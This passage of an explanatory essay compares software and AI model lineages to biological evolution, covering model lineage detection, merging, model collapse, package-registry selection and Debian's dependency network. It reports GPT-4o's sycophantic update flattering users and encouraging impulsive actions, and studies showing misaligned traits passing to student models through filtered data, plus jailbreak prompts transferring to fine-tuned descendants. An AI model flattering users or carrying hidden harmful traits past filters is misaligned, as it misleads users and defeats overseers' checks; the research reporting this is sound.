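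Evidence that one AI model derives from another can have commercial consequences. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group looked at how the spread of certain weights changes from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that Pangu derived from Qwen, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir's own tool for identifying a model's parent withholds judgment when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. In a small test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons.

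Companies keep many models' weights secret, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer which model was fine-tuned from which using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's children, meaning the models fine-tuned from it, inherit the increase. If model B assigns high probabilities to everything model A was trained on, and to one further set of examples, then B is probably A's child. In 25 small trees, this method identified 74% of parents, while guessing identified 17% or less. The conditions were favorable because the investigator had the actual training examples and no model in the tree was missing.

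Flaws pass down the same way. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that prompts designed to make a base model misbehave work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

### Models with several parents

Developers also merge models, usually by averaging their corresponding weights. This normally fails for models trained separately. The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting what the network computes, so neuron 12 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fine-tuning mostly preserves this order, so the neurons in descendants of the same base model still correspond.

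Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models in that atlas. Merged language models also did well, with descendants' downloads about 30% higher than those of their unmerged siblings. People presumably choose good models to merge, so merging may not be the reason for the higher downloads.

The philosophers' worry about too many parents is less serious here than for pasted code, because the proportions of a merge can be read back from the result. If a model is 70% A and 30% B, each of its weights is 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's, and with hundreds of thousands of weights to compare, ordinary regression should find the two proportions. In practice A and B are so similar that regression on the raw weights gives noise. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the proportions to add up to one, which amounts to subtracting the shared base model $x_0$ from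 everything:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the merged model, the $x_i$ are its possible parents and the $\beta_i$ are their shares. The remainder of each parent is the change from its own fine-tuning, and these changes usually differ greatly. For one merge with a published recipe, the method recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

With these proportions, someone applying the Price equation could credit A with 0.7 of a descendant and B with 0.3. But further training quickly weakens the evidence of a merge. On the tool's scale, an exact merge scores close to 1 and a merge followed by fine-tuning only about 0.4, while a model that isn't a merge can reach about 0.25.

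### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also inherit traits from another without receiving any of its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher". The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and comparing their weights will not reveal the connection.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that don't appear in that output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the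 time. Afterward, it did so more than 60% of the time.

Students also picked up harmful traits. When the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code, about 10% of its student's answers to harmless questions were misaligned, endorsing things like crime or violence. This was about ten times the rate for students of normal teachers. It happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training students on filtered solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

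Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. In a simple case, the teacher and student both start with the weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher by a small amount $\delta$. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student trained to match those outputs by least squares takes a first step of $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

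$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\delta) = \eta\,|J\delta|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher or, rarely, sideways, but never away, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start with different weights, $J$ differs between them and the argument fails. In the experiments, preferences passed reliably only between models with the same base or closely matched bases.

Two later studies disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in training.

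But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect with all the weights in training, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. They also found it between models with different starting weights, different training data and even different designs. It was usually far weaker there, as these results for number lists show:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
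|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal. Pythia and OLMo are families of open-weight models, and most of the ones tested had only 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The last column covers only the successful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller than the figures there.

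Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies, and the lists produced 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. The difference between related and unrelated models also largely disappeared when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Those include the probability of the animal's name, so the trait is much less hidden in that kind of training.

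Filters that look for explicit mentions of a trait are not enough to stop it from passing between models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it could rise even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

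### What a lineage loses

Models also lose traits when they are repeatedly trained on model output. They lose rare knowledge first and drift toward their most common behavior. Researchers call this model collapse, and several have compared it to genetic drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) extends the comparison into a general account of AI models as populations and tests its predictions in simulations and real models.

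His simplest model treats knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency. A child receives $n$ samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies in them, so any item missing from the samples is lost. Biologists model genetic drift the same way. Diversity, defined as the chance that two random samples differ, is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/n$ each generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations.

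Among real networks, some text-like generators lost diversity more slowly than this because they also produced items that were not in their training data. An image generator lost it faster, going from 30 kinds of handwritten digit to one after 15 generations of training on its own output. When 10% of each generation's training data was real, it kept all 30.

Real data acts like immigration. If each generation also receives $m$ real samples, and $m$ is small compared with $n$, diversity settles at a fraction of about

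$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of its original level. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the child sees two hundred samples of model output or two million. What matters is the number of real examples and not their share.

That much real data is too little to preserve rare knowledge reliably. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000, and losing it barely changes the overall measure of diversity. The formula also describes the idealized model. The experiments with trained networks confirmed that real data helps, but they did not establish the exact rule.

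Gilestro compares merging to sexual reproduction, since it can bring together skills from different lineages. Merges of three specialized language models scored 0.65 across all their tasks, compared with 0.59 for the best parent. On harder tasks, averaging diluted each parent's skill, and the merge did no better than the best parent. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one worked better. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same objection to Darwin in 1867, arguing that if offspring are an average of their parents, a rare improvement is diluted away. Genes avoid this dilution because offspring inherit them whole, while averaging blends the parents' weights.

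Repeated merging lowered accuracy in an experiment by Gilestro, in which three lineages of a small language model learned a new skill in each of six generations. Lineages that merged with another lineage every time fell to an accuracy of 0.27, while those that never merged reached 0.80 and those that could refuse a merge reached about 0.79. Gilestro had expected them to refuse when a partner had nothing new to offer, but refusals rose with each generation regardless. He could not tell whether the cause was the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held.

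He also tried to create separate species, meaning lineages that can no longer merge. In organisms, two isolated populations can become incompatible through changes that are harmless in each population but harmful in combination. The models did not become incompatible in this way. Image classifiers trained apart on different classes, for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training, still merged well. Merges failed when the parents had learned contradictory conventions, such as one model answering "yes" or "no" and the other answering the same kind of question with "1" or "2". Across 39 pairs of language models, merges tended to go worse when the parents disagreed on more of the same questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.45). The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relation to how badly the merge went.

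## What selects among programs, and how to tell selection from luck

Faithful copying keeps a trait in a lineage, but the trait spreads only if something keeps choosing the variants that have it. In software, people do much of the choosing and other programs do some of it:

| What does the choosing | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Users | Programs that do the job and are easy to get |
| Developers picking dependencies | Useful functions, clear documentation, active maintenance |
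| Installers | Versions that fit with everything else in the project |
| Markets | Programs that earn more than they cost |
| Benchmarks | High scores on whatever the benchmark tests |

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) divides a developer's decision into whether to use outside code at all, which package to pick, which version, and whether something already in the project would do. Developers select among lineages when they pick a package and within a lineage when they pick a version. Some organizations narrow the choice by allowing only trusted publishers.

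These choices can conflict. Suppose the maintainer of a date package fixes a security flaw by changing the inputs a function accepts. Developers who care about security want the new version, but an installer may reject it if another package still requires the old one.

A download count reflects both these choices and luck, so we can't infer from it why a package spread. Krapivsky and Redner's model produced hubs even though its files did nothing. Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution*, likewise attribute Debian's few giant packages to random growth in proportion to size. To show selection, we need to know how widely a variant can spread by luck alone.

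### How often the better variant loses

Suppose 1,000 projects all use the same date package, and one switches to a new fork. Biologists would model what happens next with a Moran process. At each step, one project passes its choice of package to another picked at random, which drops its old one. Eventually all 1,000 projects use the same package again, which biologists call fixation.

If the fork is exactly as good as its rivals, each of the 1,000 starting copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. The neutral benchmark, the fork's chance of taking over by drift, is therefore 1 in 1,000, or $1/N$ in a population of $N$, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) also derives.

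Now suppose the fork has relative fitness $r$, so that a project using it is $r$ times as likely as any other project to pass on its choice. Whenever the number of copies changes, it is then $r$ times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, however many copies there are. If $\phi_i$ is the chance of takeover starting from $i$ copies, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{r\,\phi_{i+1} + \phi_{i-1}}{r+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \phi_{i+1} - \phi_i = \frac{\phi_i - \phi_{i-1}}{r}$$

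Each extra copy adds $1/r$ times as much to the chance as the copy before it. The chance is 0 with no copies and 1 with $N$ copies, so the additions must sum to 1:

$$\phi_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{r} + \dots + \frac{1}{r^{N-1}}\right) = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \phi_1 = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - r^{-N}}$$

For 1,000 projects, the formula gives these results:

| Relative fitness of the new fork | Chance of taking over | One takeover per |
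|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004% | 2.3 million forks |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.1% | 1,000 forks |
| 1.001 | 0.16% | 630 forks |
| 1.01 | 0.99% | 101 forks |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 11 forks |
| 2 | 50% | 2 forks |

A fork that is 1% better is about ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still fails to take over 99 times out of 100. Most of these failures happen early, when the fork has so few copies that a little bad luck can eliminate it.

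The formula also shows why a takeover is weak evidence of quality. Suppose one new fork in a hundred is 1% better than the existing package and the other 99 are no better or worse. Out of 100,000 forks, the 1,000 better ones produce about 10 takeovers and the 99,000 neutral ones produce 99, so only about one winner in eleven is better than the package it replaced. A takeover is stronger evidence in a larger population, because a neutral fork's chance of taking over shrinks as $N$ grows, while a better fork's chance stays near 1%.

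Real projects don't copy one another at random, and the network that connects them can change a better variant's chance of taking over. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a star-shaped network, in which one central member is linked to all the others. A large star roughly doubles the chance that a slightly better variant takes over if each step begins with a member reproducing, but lowers that chance if each step begins with a member dying and its neighbors competing to fill the gap. A developer who drops a broken package and then looks for a replacement resembles the second case. Package networks also have hubs, so their shape could help or hinder a better package, depending on what prompts people to switch.

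### When popularity attracts users

A copy's fitness often depends on how common its variant is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. For example, programmers have good reasons to learn a language that many others know, because they can get help with it and share code.

Valverde and colleagues describe such choices with a formula they take from Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*:

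$$\Pi(z) \propto \Phi(z)\,p^{J}$$

Here $\Pi(z)$ is the probability that someone chooses variant $z$, $\Phi(z)$ is its attraction on merit, and $p$ is its current share of the population. Merit enters as $\Phi(z) = e^{\beta z}$, where $z$ now stands for the variant's quality and $\beta$ measures how clearly people can see differences in quality. The exponent $J$ measures imitation:

- **$J = 0$.** Popularity has no effect on the choice. Two equally good languages attract the same number of newcomers, even if one has ten users and the other a million.
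- **$J = 1$.** A language attracts newcomers in proportion to its share. If nobody can see any difference in quality, this is neutral copying.
- **$J > 1$.** Popular languages attract more than their share, because people conform.

Valverde and colleagues call $J = 0$ frequency-independent. Each person's choice is then independent of popularity, but fitness is not, if we measure it as new copies per existing copy. With $J = 0$, each user of the ten-user language brings in 100,000 times as many newcomers as each user of the million-user language. Fitness measured this way is independent of popularity only when $J = 1$.

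Conformity creates a barrier to new variants. Suppose one person out of $N$ uses a new language and everyone else uses the old one. The new language will keep at least one user in the next round, on average, only if

$$\frac{\Phi_{\text{new}}}{\Phi_{\text{old}}} \ge (N-1)^{J-1}$$

Vidiella and colleagues state the same condition in logarithms, as a minimum improvement in quality of $\frac{J-1}{\beta}\ln(N-1)$. The barrier rises steeply with $J$:

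| $J$ | How many times as attractive the new language must be, among 1,000 people | Among 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 999 | 999,999 |

With $J = 1.5$, an old language can therefore keep a thousand programmers even when a new language is 30 times as attractive on merit. This barrier holds only on average, so a new language may still overcome it by luck.

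Vidiella and colleagues simulated 1,000 people choosing repeatedly, with a few inventing new variants in each round. Without imitation, quality rose smoothly. With imitation at $J = 1.5$, it stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, without any outside shock. The jumps came when someone in the minority found an improvement large enough to clear the barrier. If people could not see quality at all, most never left their first choice. Quality rose fastest at about $J = 1.1$, because a little imitation spread good inventions and filtered out worse ones.

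The history of programming languages also has quiet periods and bursts, but this pattern doesn't establish imitation as the cause. Valverde and colleagues suggest that cheap microprocessors may have set off a burst after 1972. The distribution of popularity among languages isn't decisive either, because the observed curve can be produced both by a model of random reinforcement and removal and by a model in which languages compete for programmers. In its simplest form, though, the competition model predicts that only as many languages survive as a typical programmer knows.

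### Do developers follow the crowd?

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested whether popularity attracts users by artificially raising the star counts of new Python packages on GitHub, where users star projects to show approval. They picked 100 of 622 packages at random, had acquaintances star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. The median package gained 19 stars in the group without bought stars and 69 in the group with them. Over the next five months, neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the packages that weren't picked.

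Shen and Sood then inflated the download counts of 4,814 packages by running a script that downloaded each one 100 times. The packages attracted no detectable extra downloads compared with 19,102 others. In an earlier experimental music market, showing download counts had made the leading songs even more successful. Shen and Sood's suggested explanation is that developers check packages more carefully than listeners check songs, because a bad dependency can break their program.

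The doses were small, and the second experiment could not rule out an increase in average downloads of up to 73%. Fake stars also lack the practical advantages of real popularity. A widely used language comes with more libraries, more answers to common questions and more colleagues who know it. The experiments are evidence against blind imitation of a displayed number, which is only one part of what $J$ represents.

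AI models may follow popularity more closely than people do. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from 2024 or earlier 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. The prompt told them to use some outside library, but other wordings produced similar preferences. For new projects that called for high performance, where Python is a poor choice, the models chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust, which is faster.

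If models learn these habits from existing code, a library's past popularity leads them to keep choosing it, whether or not it suits the task. But agents that work on existing projects seem to use a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different packages in 7,888 changes that AI agents proposed to real projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, so the variety probably reflects what people had already chosen for those projects.

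### Measuring selection from records

Selection is easier to detect from changes over time than from a single ranking. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) grouped American baby names by how common they were and estimated how fast each group grew or shrank. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year on average, and names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. Neutral copying would not produce this difference. Earlier studies that looked only at how popularity was distributed could not rule out neutral copying.

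Biblical names grew faster than other names at every level of popularity. Comparing equally popular names separates the advantage of a trait from the effect of being common or rare. The same could be done for software by comparing the growth of equally popular date packages with and without time zone support.

Ruling out luck doesn't identify the cause. In a record of 153 dog breeds over 80 years, the rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average. Owners could have valued rarity, but Newberry and Plotkin got nearly the same pattern from a simulation in which owners preferred newer breeds. A preference for new software packages could likewise look like a preference for rare ones, because new packages are usually rare.

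### An audit of four package registries

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Interface-Variant Dynamics in Software Ecosystems*, tried to measure selection by installers. They studied the package registries npm (JavaScript), Maven Central (Java), PyPI (Python) and crates.io (Rust). A package usually declares which versions of each dependency it accepts, and the installer looks for a combination that satisfies every declaration. Of 10,006 declarations, 1,585 (15.8%) excluded the dependency's latest release.

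Alpay and Başaran ran 2,100 probes, in which they had the real installers try to find a working combination. Some probes involved a declaration that excluded the latest release, and others, for comparison, involved one that accepted it. They defined a selection coefficient for each registry as

$$s = \ln\frac{\text{success rate when the latest release is excluded}}{\text{success rate when it is accepted}}$$

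If the success rates were 30% and 90%, for example, $s$ would be $\ln(1/3)$, or about −1.1. A value of zero means that a mismatch costs nothing. The results differed enormously between registries:

| Registry | Failures when the latest release is excluded | $s$ (95% interval) | Simulated chance of takeover | Neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 13.2% | −0.131 (−0.169 to −0.094) | 0.017% | 0.059% |
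| Maven | 75.8% | −1.286 (−1.457 to −1.118) | 0% | 0.108% |
| PyPI | 90.2% | −2.185 (−2.670 to −1.808) | 0% | 0.106% |
| Cargo | 0.8% | −0.007 (−0.024 to 0.008) | 0.063% | 0.114% |

On npm, installation across a mismatch succeeded 88% as often as in the comparison probes. The figure was 28% on Maven, 11% on PyPI and 99% on Cargo. Cargo shows no detectable selection, because the interval for its selection estimate includes zero. One likely reason for the higher rates on npm and Cargo is that they can install two versions of a package side by side.

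The sizes of the larger coefficients are uncertain. In calibration tests, about a third of the incompatibilities that Alpay and Başaran's checker reported were false. Correcting for this changes Maven's coefficient from −1.286 to −6.77 and PyPI's from −2.185 to −5.85, which reverses their order.

The negative signs come from a penalty for differing from neighbors, and don't mean that new versions are worse. In the model, every package, old or new, receives a penalty of $s$ times the share of its neighbors that have a different version. A new version surrounded by old ones receives the full penalty, but if it spreads to most of the network, the remaining old versions are penalized more. This is frequency-dependent selection in favor of the majority, and it creates a barrier much like the one from conformity.

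To estimate the chances of takeover, Alpay and Başaran put each registry's $s$ into a copying process similar to Moran's and simulated it on that registry's actual dependency network. In all four registries, the new variant had a lower chance of takeover than the neutral benchmark. They don't count this as independent evidence, because the result follows from the penalty on newcomers already built into the model. For Cargo, the simulated chance is clearly below neutral only because the simulation treats the estimate of $s$, −0.007, as exact when the true value could be zero.

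An independent test used records of what packages had actually done. It covered 274 histories, called lineages, of how successive releases of a package treated a new version of one of its dependencies. In 47 of these, the package still excluded the new version after one year, and 16 of the 47 accepted it within four years. The aim was to see whether the results from the installers could predict which 16.

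Adding the installer results did not improve the forecasts of which packages would switch. Alpay and Başaran scored the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random package that switched above a random one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A forecast from age alone scored 0.54, and adding the installer results lowered this to 0.51. Age alone also had the better Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better), at 0.24 compared with 0.28 with the installer results. Giving every package a 34% chance would have scored 0.22, so neither forecast was useful.

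With only 47 cases, though, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.09, so a moderately useful signal could easily have gone unnoticed. The failure therefore doesn't show that compatibility is irrelevant to adoption.

Whether a package's declaration allowed the new version seemed to be a much better predictor. When Alpay and Başaran labelled each history this way, the label explained most of the difference in later adoption, and shuffling the labels removed the effect. But the label comes from the same compatibility check that defines adoption, so it already includes part of the outcome it is used to predict. They treat it as a diagnostic, not as a test of selection.

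### What a decisive test would need

A better test would measure a trait before adoption begins, without using adoption data. It would also allow for the new version being better or worse than the old one, which a symmetric penalty cannot do. And it would check whether the resulting programs work, since the audit checked only whether the installer could find a combination of versions.

A study of compatibility's effects would have to compare packages of similar age, popularity and maintenance. On npm, packages accepted the latest version of a dependency 79% of the time when the dependency was neglected and 44% when it was actively maintained. On Maven the difference was reversed, at 45% and 63%. Researchers who ignored maintenance could easily mistake its effects for those of compatibility.

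The test would also need many repetitions. In the Moran example, 500 separate launches of a neutral fork would produce an average of 0.5 takeovers, and 500 launches of a fork that is 1% better would produce an average of five. Takeovers are slow, so it is more practical to measure growth over a fixed period.

The best evidence would come from an experiment. Shen and Sood suggest publishing the same harmless package under different names and varying only its apparent popularity. A test of selection could instead keep apparent popularity equal and vary a useful trait, such as time zone handling. If the versions with the trait grew faster across many pairs of packages, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

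### Did user approval select a flattering GPT-4o?

Sometimes the people who chose a variant explain why, so nobody has to infer the reason from statistics. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

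User approval had affected the update in two ways, first through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

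This resembles selection among responses. In an idealized version of the training, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. That is the formula for $\Pi$ with $J = 1$. But the model has no rival copies at this stage, and training keeps changing a single set of weights. The adjustments also alter how the model answers questions it never saw in training. If the variants are models, the training is therefore directed change, even though OpenAI wanted a more helpful model, not a flattering one.

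Selection among models came afterward, when OpenAI chose between the new version and the old one. Results from standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery at this stage. It launched the update because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Withdrawing the update was also selection, because it put the older version back into service.

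The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which helped shape the model and which OpenAI also uses in trials to judge whether a model is an improvement. If users tend to approve of flattery, the trial will favor the same fault that the training produced. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but OpenAI overruled them.

OpenAI responded by changing what it selects for. It added tests for flattery, decided behavior problems could block a launch even when user trials went well, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

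## What Linux and Debian look like to an ecologist

Tests of selection need long records of which variants survived. Biologists seldom have such records because few organisms leave fossils, and the fossils are often hard to date. The record for Linux is much better. A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that combines the Linux kernel, the program that controls the hardware, with a set of packages. Open-source licences let anyone copy a distribution, change it and publish the result under a new name, and people have done so hundreds of times.

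Debian, founded in 1993, is one of the oldest distributions. *Debsources* (Caneill and Zacchiroli, 2014) gives the exact date of every stable release from June 1996 onward. Public archives hold the releases, so a biologist can look up which packages each one contained and what those packages needed to run. The record has some gaps. For example, the first two releases lack the source indexes that later ones have, and Caneill and Zacchiroli left them out of their database.

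### Modules and conflicts in Debian

In *Evolution of a modular software network* (2011), Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin studied Debian's first ten major releases as ecologists would study a growing community of species. From the first release to the tenth, the number of packages rose from 448 to 28,245 and the number of dependencies from 539 to 101,521. Conflicts, in which having one package prevents the installation of another, rose from 28 to 4,755.

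The team then looked for modules, groups of packages that depend heavily on one another and little on anything outside the group. The usual measure is modularity:

$$Q = (\text{share of links inside modules}) - (\text{share expected by chance})$$

"By chance" means that the links are random but each package keeps the same number of links. An algorithm tries many ways of grouping the packages and keeps the one with the highest $Q$ it finds. In Debian, about 68% of dependencies fell inside modules and $Q$ was between 0.50 and 0.56, so only about 15% would have fallen there by chance.

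The increase in modularity that Fortuna and colleagues report is in a Z-score, while $Q$ itself stayed within that narrow range. To calculate the score, they randomly rewired each release's dependencies 1,000 times, subtracted the rewired networks' average $Q$ from the release's actual $Q$, and divided by the standard deviation of the rewired networks' $Q$ values. The score rose from 10 in the first release to 136 in the sixth, then fell to around 45. Random rewiring usually produces less variation in $Q$ in larger networks, so some of the rise may reflect Debian's growth.

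Later releases give clearer evidence. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) covered 14 releases and found that $Q$ rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 after the eighth.

As Debian grew, the share of conflicts that fell inside modules rose from 50% to 74%. Villegas and colleagues explain that developers mostly use conflicts to avoid duplication when several packages offer the same service, so the rise is not necessarily a sign of bad design. Packages that offer the same service probably need many of the same libraries, which would put them in the same module.

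To find out how many packages can work together, Fortuna and colleagues simulated a computer whose owner installs software at random:

1. Pick a package at random and find everything it needs, directly or indirectly.
2. Discard the package if it, or anything it needs, conflicts with something already on the computer. Also discard it if an earlier step discarded something it needs.
3. Otherwise, install it along with everything it needs.
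4. Continue until no packages are left to try.

They ran this 1,000 times for each release. The share of packages that the computer could install fell from 95.7% to 71.1% over the ten releases. Conflicts per package nearly tripled in the same period, so a fall is not surprising.

To isolate the effect of modularity, the team repeated the test with randomly rewired dependencies and the original conflicts. In eight of the ten releases, the real network accommodated significantly more packages than the rewired ones. But the advantage was small through the seventh release, averaging 1.7 standard deviations, and those releases include the whole rise in the modularity score. In the last three releases, the advantage jumped to between 18 and 30 standard deviations, although the modularity score was by then lower and flat.

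Modularity alone therefore can't explain the advantage. The location of the conflicts probably matters too, because a conflict inside a module excludes one package and some of its neighbors, while a conflict between modules can exclude packages across the system. Rewiring also changes more than modularity, because it separates the conflicts from the dependencies around them. Since nobody tries to install all of Debian in random order, the test measures how compatible the collection is, not how well anyone's computer works.

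### Predators and prey

The study became known instead for a predator-prey comparison. Webster (2011) shared a news story headlined *Over time, Linux package dependencies show predator/prey relationship*. Slashdot's *Evolution Of Debian Package Dependencies Resemble Predator-Prey Relationships* (2011) reported that the scientists had successfully modeled dependencies this way.

Fortuna and colleagues wrote in their discussion that dependencies between packages "mimic" predator–prey interactions, and that conflicts mimic competitive exclusion, in which one species keeps a similar one out. Fortuna told Dambrot (2011), in *Tinkering with evolution*, that a package can work on a computer only if its dependencies are there too, just as a predator can colonize an island only if its prey already lives there.

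This captures what the predator needs but leaves out what it does to its prey. In the simplest equations for a population of $x$ prey and $y$ predators,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy$$

the term $-bxy$ is the prey that predators eat. It makes the two populations rise and fall in cycles. For packages, this term would have the opposite sign. When someone installs a web browser, the installer adds the libraries that the browser needs, so a popular browser makes its libraries more common. If an ecological label is needed, mutualism, in which both species benefit, fits better.

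One Slashdot reader suggested parasitism instead, with packages competing for developers. A library with thousands of dependents may well exhaust its maintainers, but the study did not measure how much time developers spent on packages.

The comparison with an island works better, because the order of arrival matters on both islands and computers. A species or package that arrives early can exclude a later one, along with everything that depends on the excluded one. However, a stronger competitor can displace a resident species on a real island, while the simulated computer never removes a package.

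### Linux distributions as species

*Macroecological and macroevolutionary patterns emerge in the universe of GNU/Linux operating systems* (Keil, Macdonald and colleagues, 2018) treats whole distributions as species and their packages as traits. It measures how common each distribution was by visits to its page on the website DistroWatch and by a voluntary register of 164,726 computers. For ancestry, it uses family trees that Linux enthusiasts had compiled up to 2012. Most distributions descend from Debian, Red Hat or SLS, the ancestor of Slackware.

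They looked for five patterns that are familiar from living species:

| Pattern in nature | Result for Linux distributions |
|---|---|
| A few species are common and most are rare | Present in both measures |
| The variance of a species' numbers over time is a power of their mean (Taylor's law) | Present, with exponents of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.2 in three datasets |
| Species with broad niches are more common | Weak or absent |
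| Diversification slows over time | Present in all three families after 2005 |
| Related species have similar traits | Present, but not strong |

The first two patterns can arise without any distribution being better than another. Keil and colleagues attribute both to random growth and decline in proportion to size, which would occur if each user had a roughly constant chance of installing or abandoning a distribution. If every distribution's popularity fluctuates by about the same percentage, one that is ten times as popular as another has a variance 100 times as large, so the exponent in Taylor's law is 2.

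In the Debian family, the rate of new distributions per existing distribution peaked around 2005, and the extinction rate peaked in 2006. In the Red Hat family, both rates peaked about three years earlier. Keil and colleagues suggest that the slowdown came because the available niches had filled up, since by then users had found distributions that did most of what they wanted.

The number of new distributions per existing distribution could have fallen each year even if every niche had stayed open. The total number ever created rose roughly in a straight line, so about the same number appeared each year. If ten new ones appear every year, the rate is 50% when 20 distributions exist and 10% when 100 do. To show that niches were filling up, we would need evidence that new distributions did worse where similar ones already existed.

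Keil and colleagues compared the packages that came with 56 descendants of Debian to test whether related distributions have similar traits. The longer ago two distributions had split, the more their packages differed, with a correlation of about 0.35. The team also tested whether each of 14,161 packages was concentrated in particular branches of the tree. The result was significant at the 5% level for 17% of them, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Ancestry therefore matters, though most packages showed no detectable trace of it.

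Keil and colleagues think the signal is weak because developers freely add packages from unrelated distributions. They compare this to horizontal gene transfer in bacteria. Many packages also appear in only a few distributions, which makes any pattern hard to detect.

Keil and colleagues write that the mechanism is not strictly Darwinian, because copies of a distribution hardly vary from one computer to another and developers control inheritance centrally, although users do select among distributions. Linux also lacks genes, behavior and most of the other mechanisms that biologists use to explain these patterns. Since the patterns appear anyway, the researchers conclude that the causes may not be biological even in nature. They used Linux as a comparison that could cast doubt on explanations in ecology, so their results are not evidence that Linux is like a living thing.

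### Genes and packages

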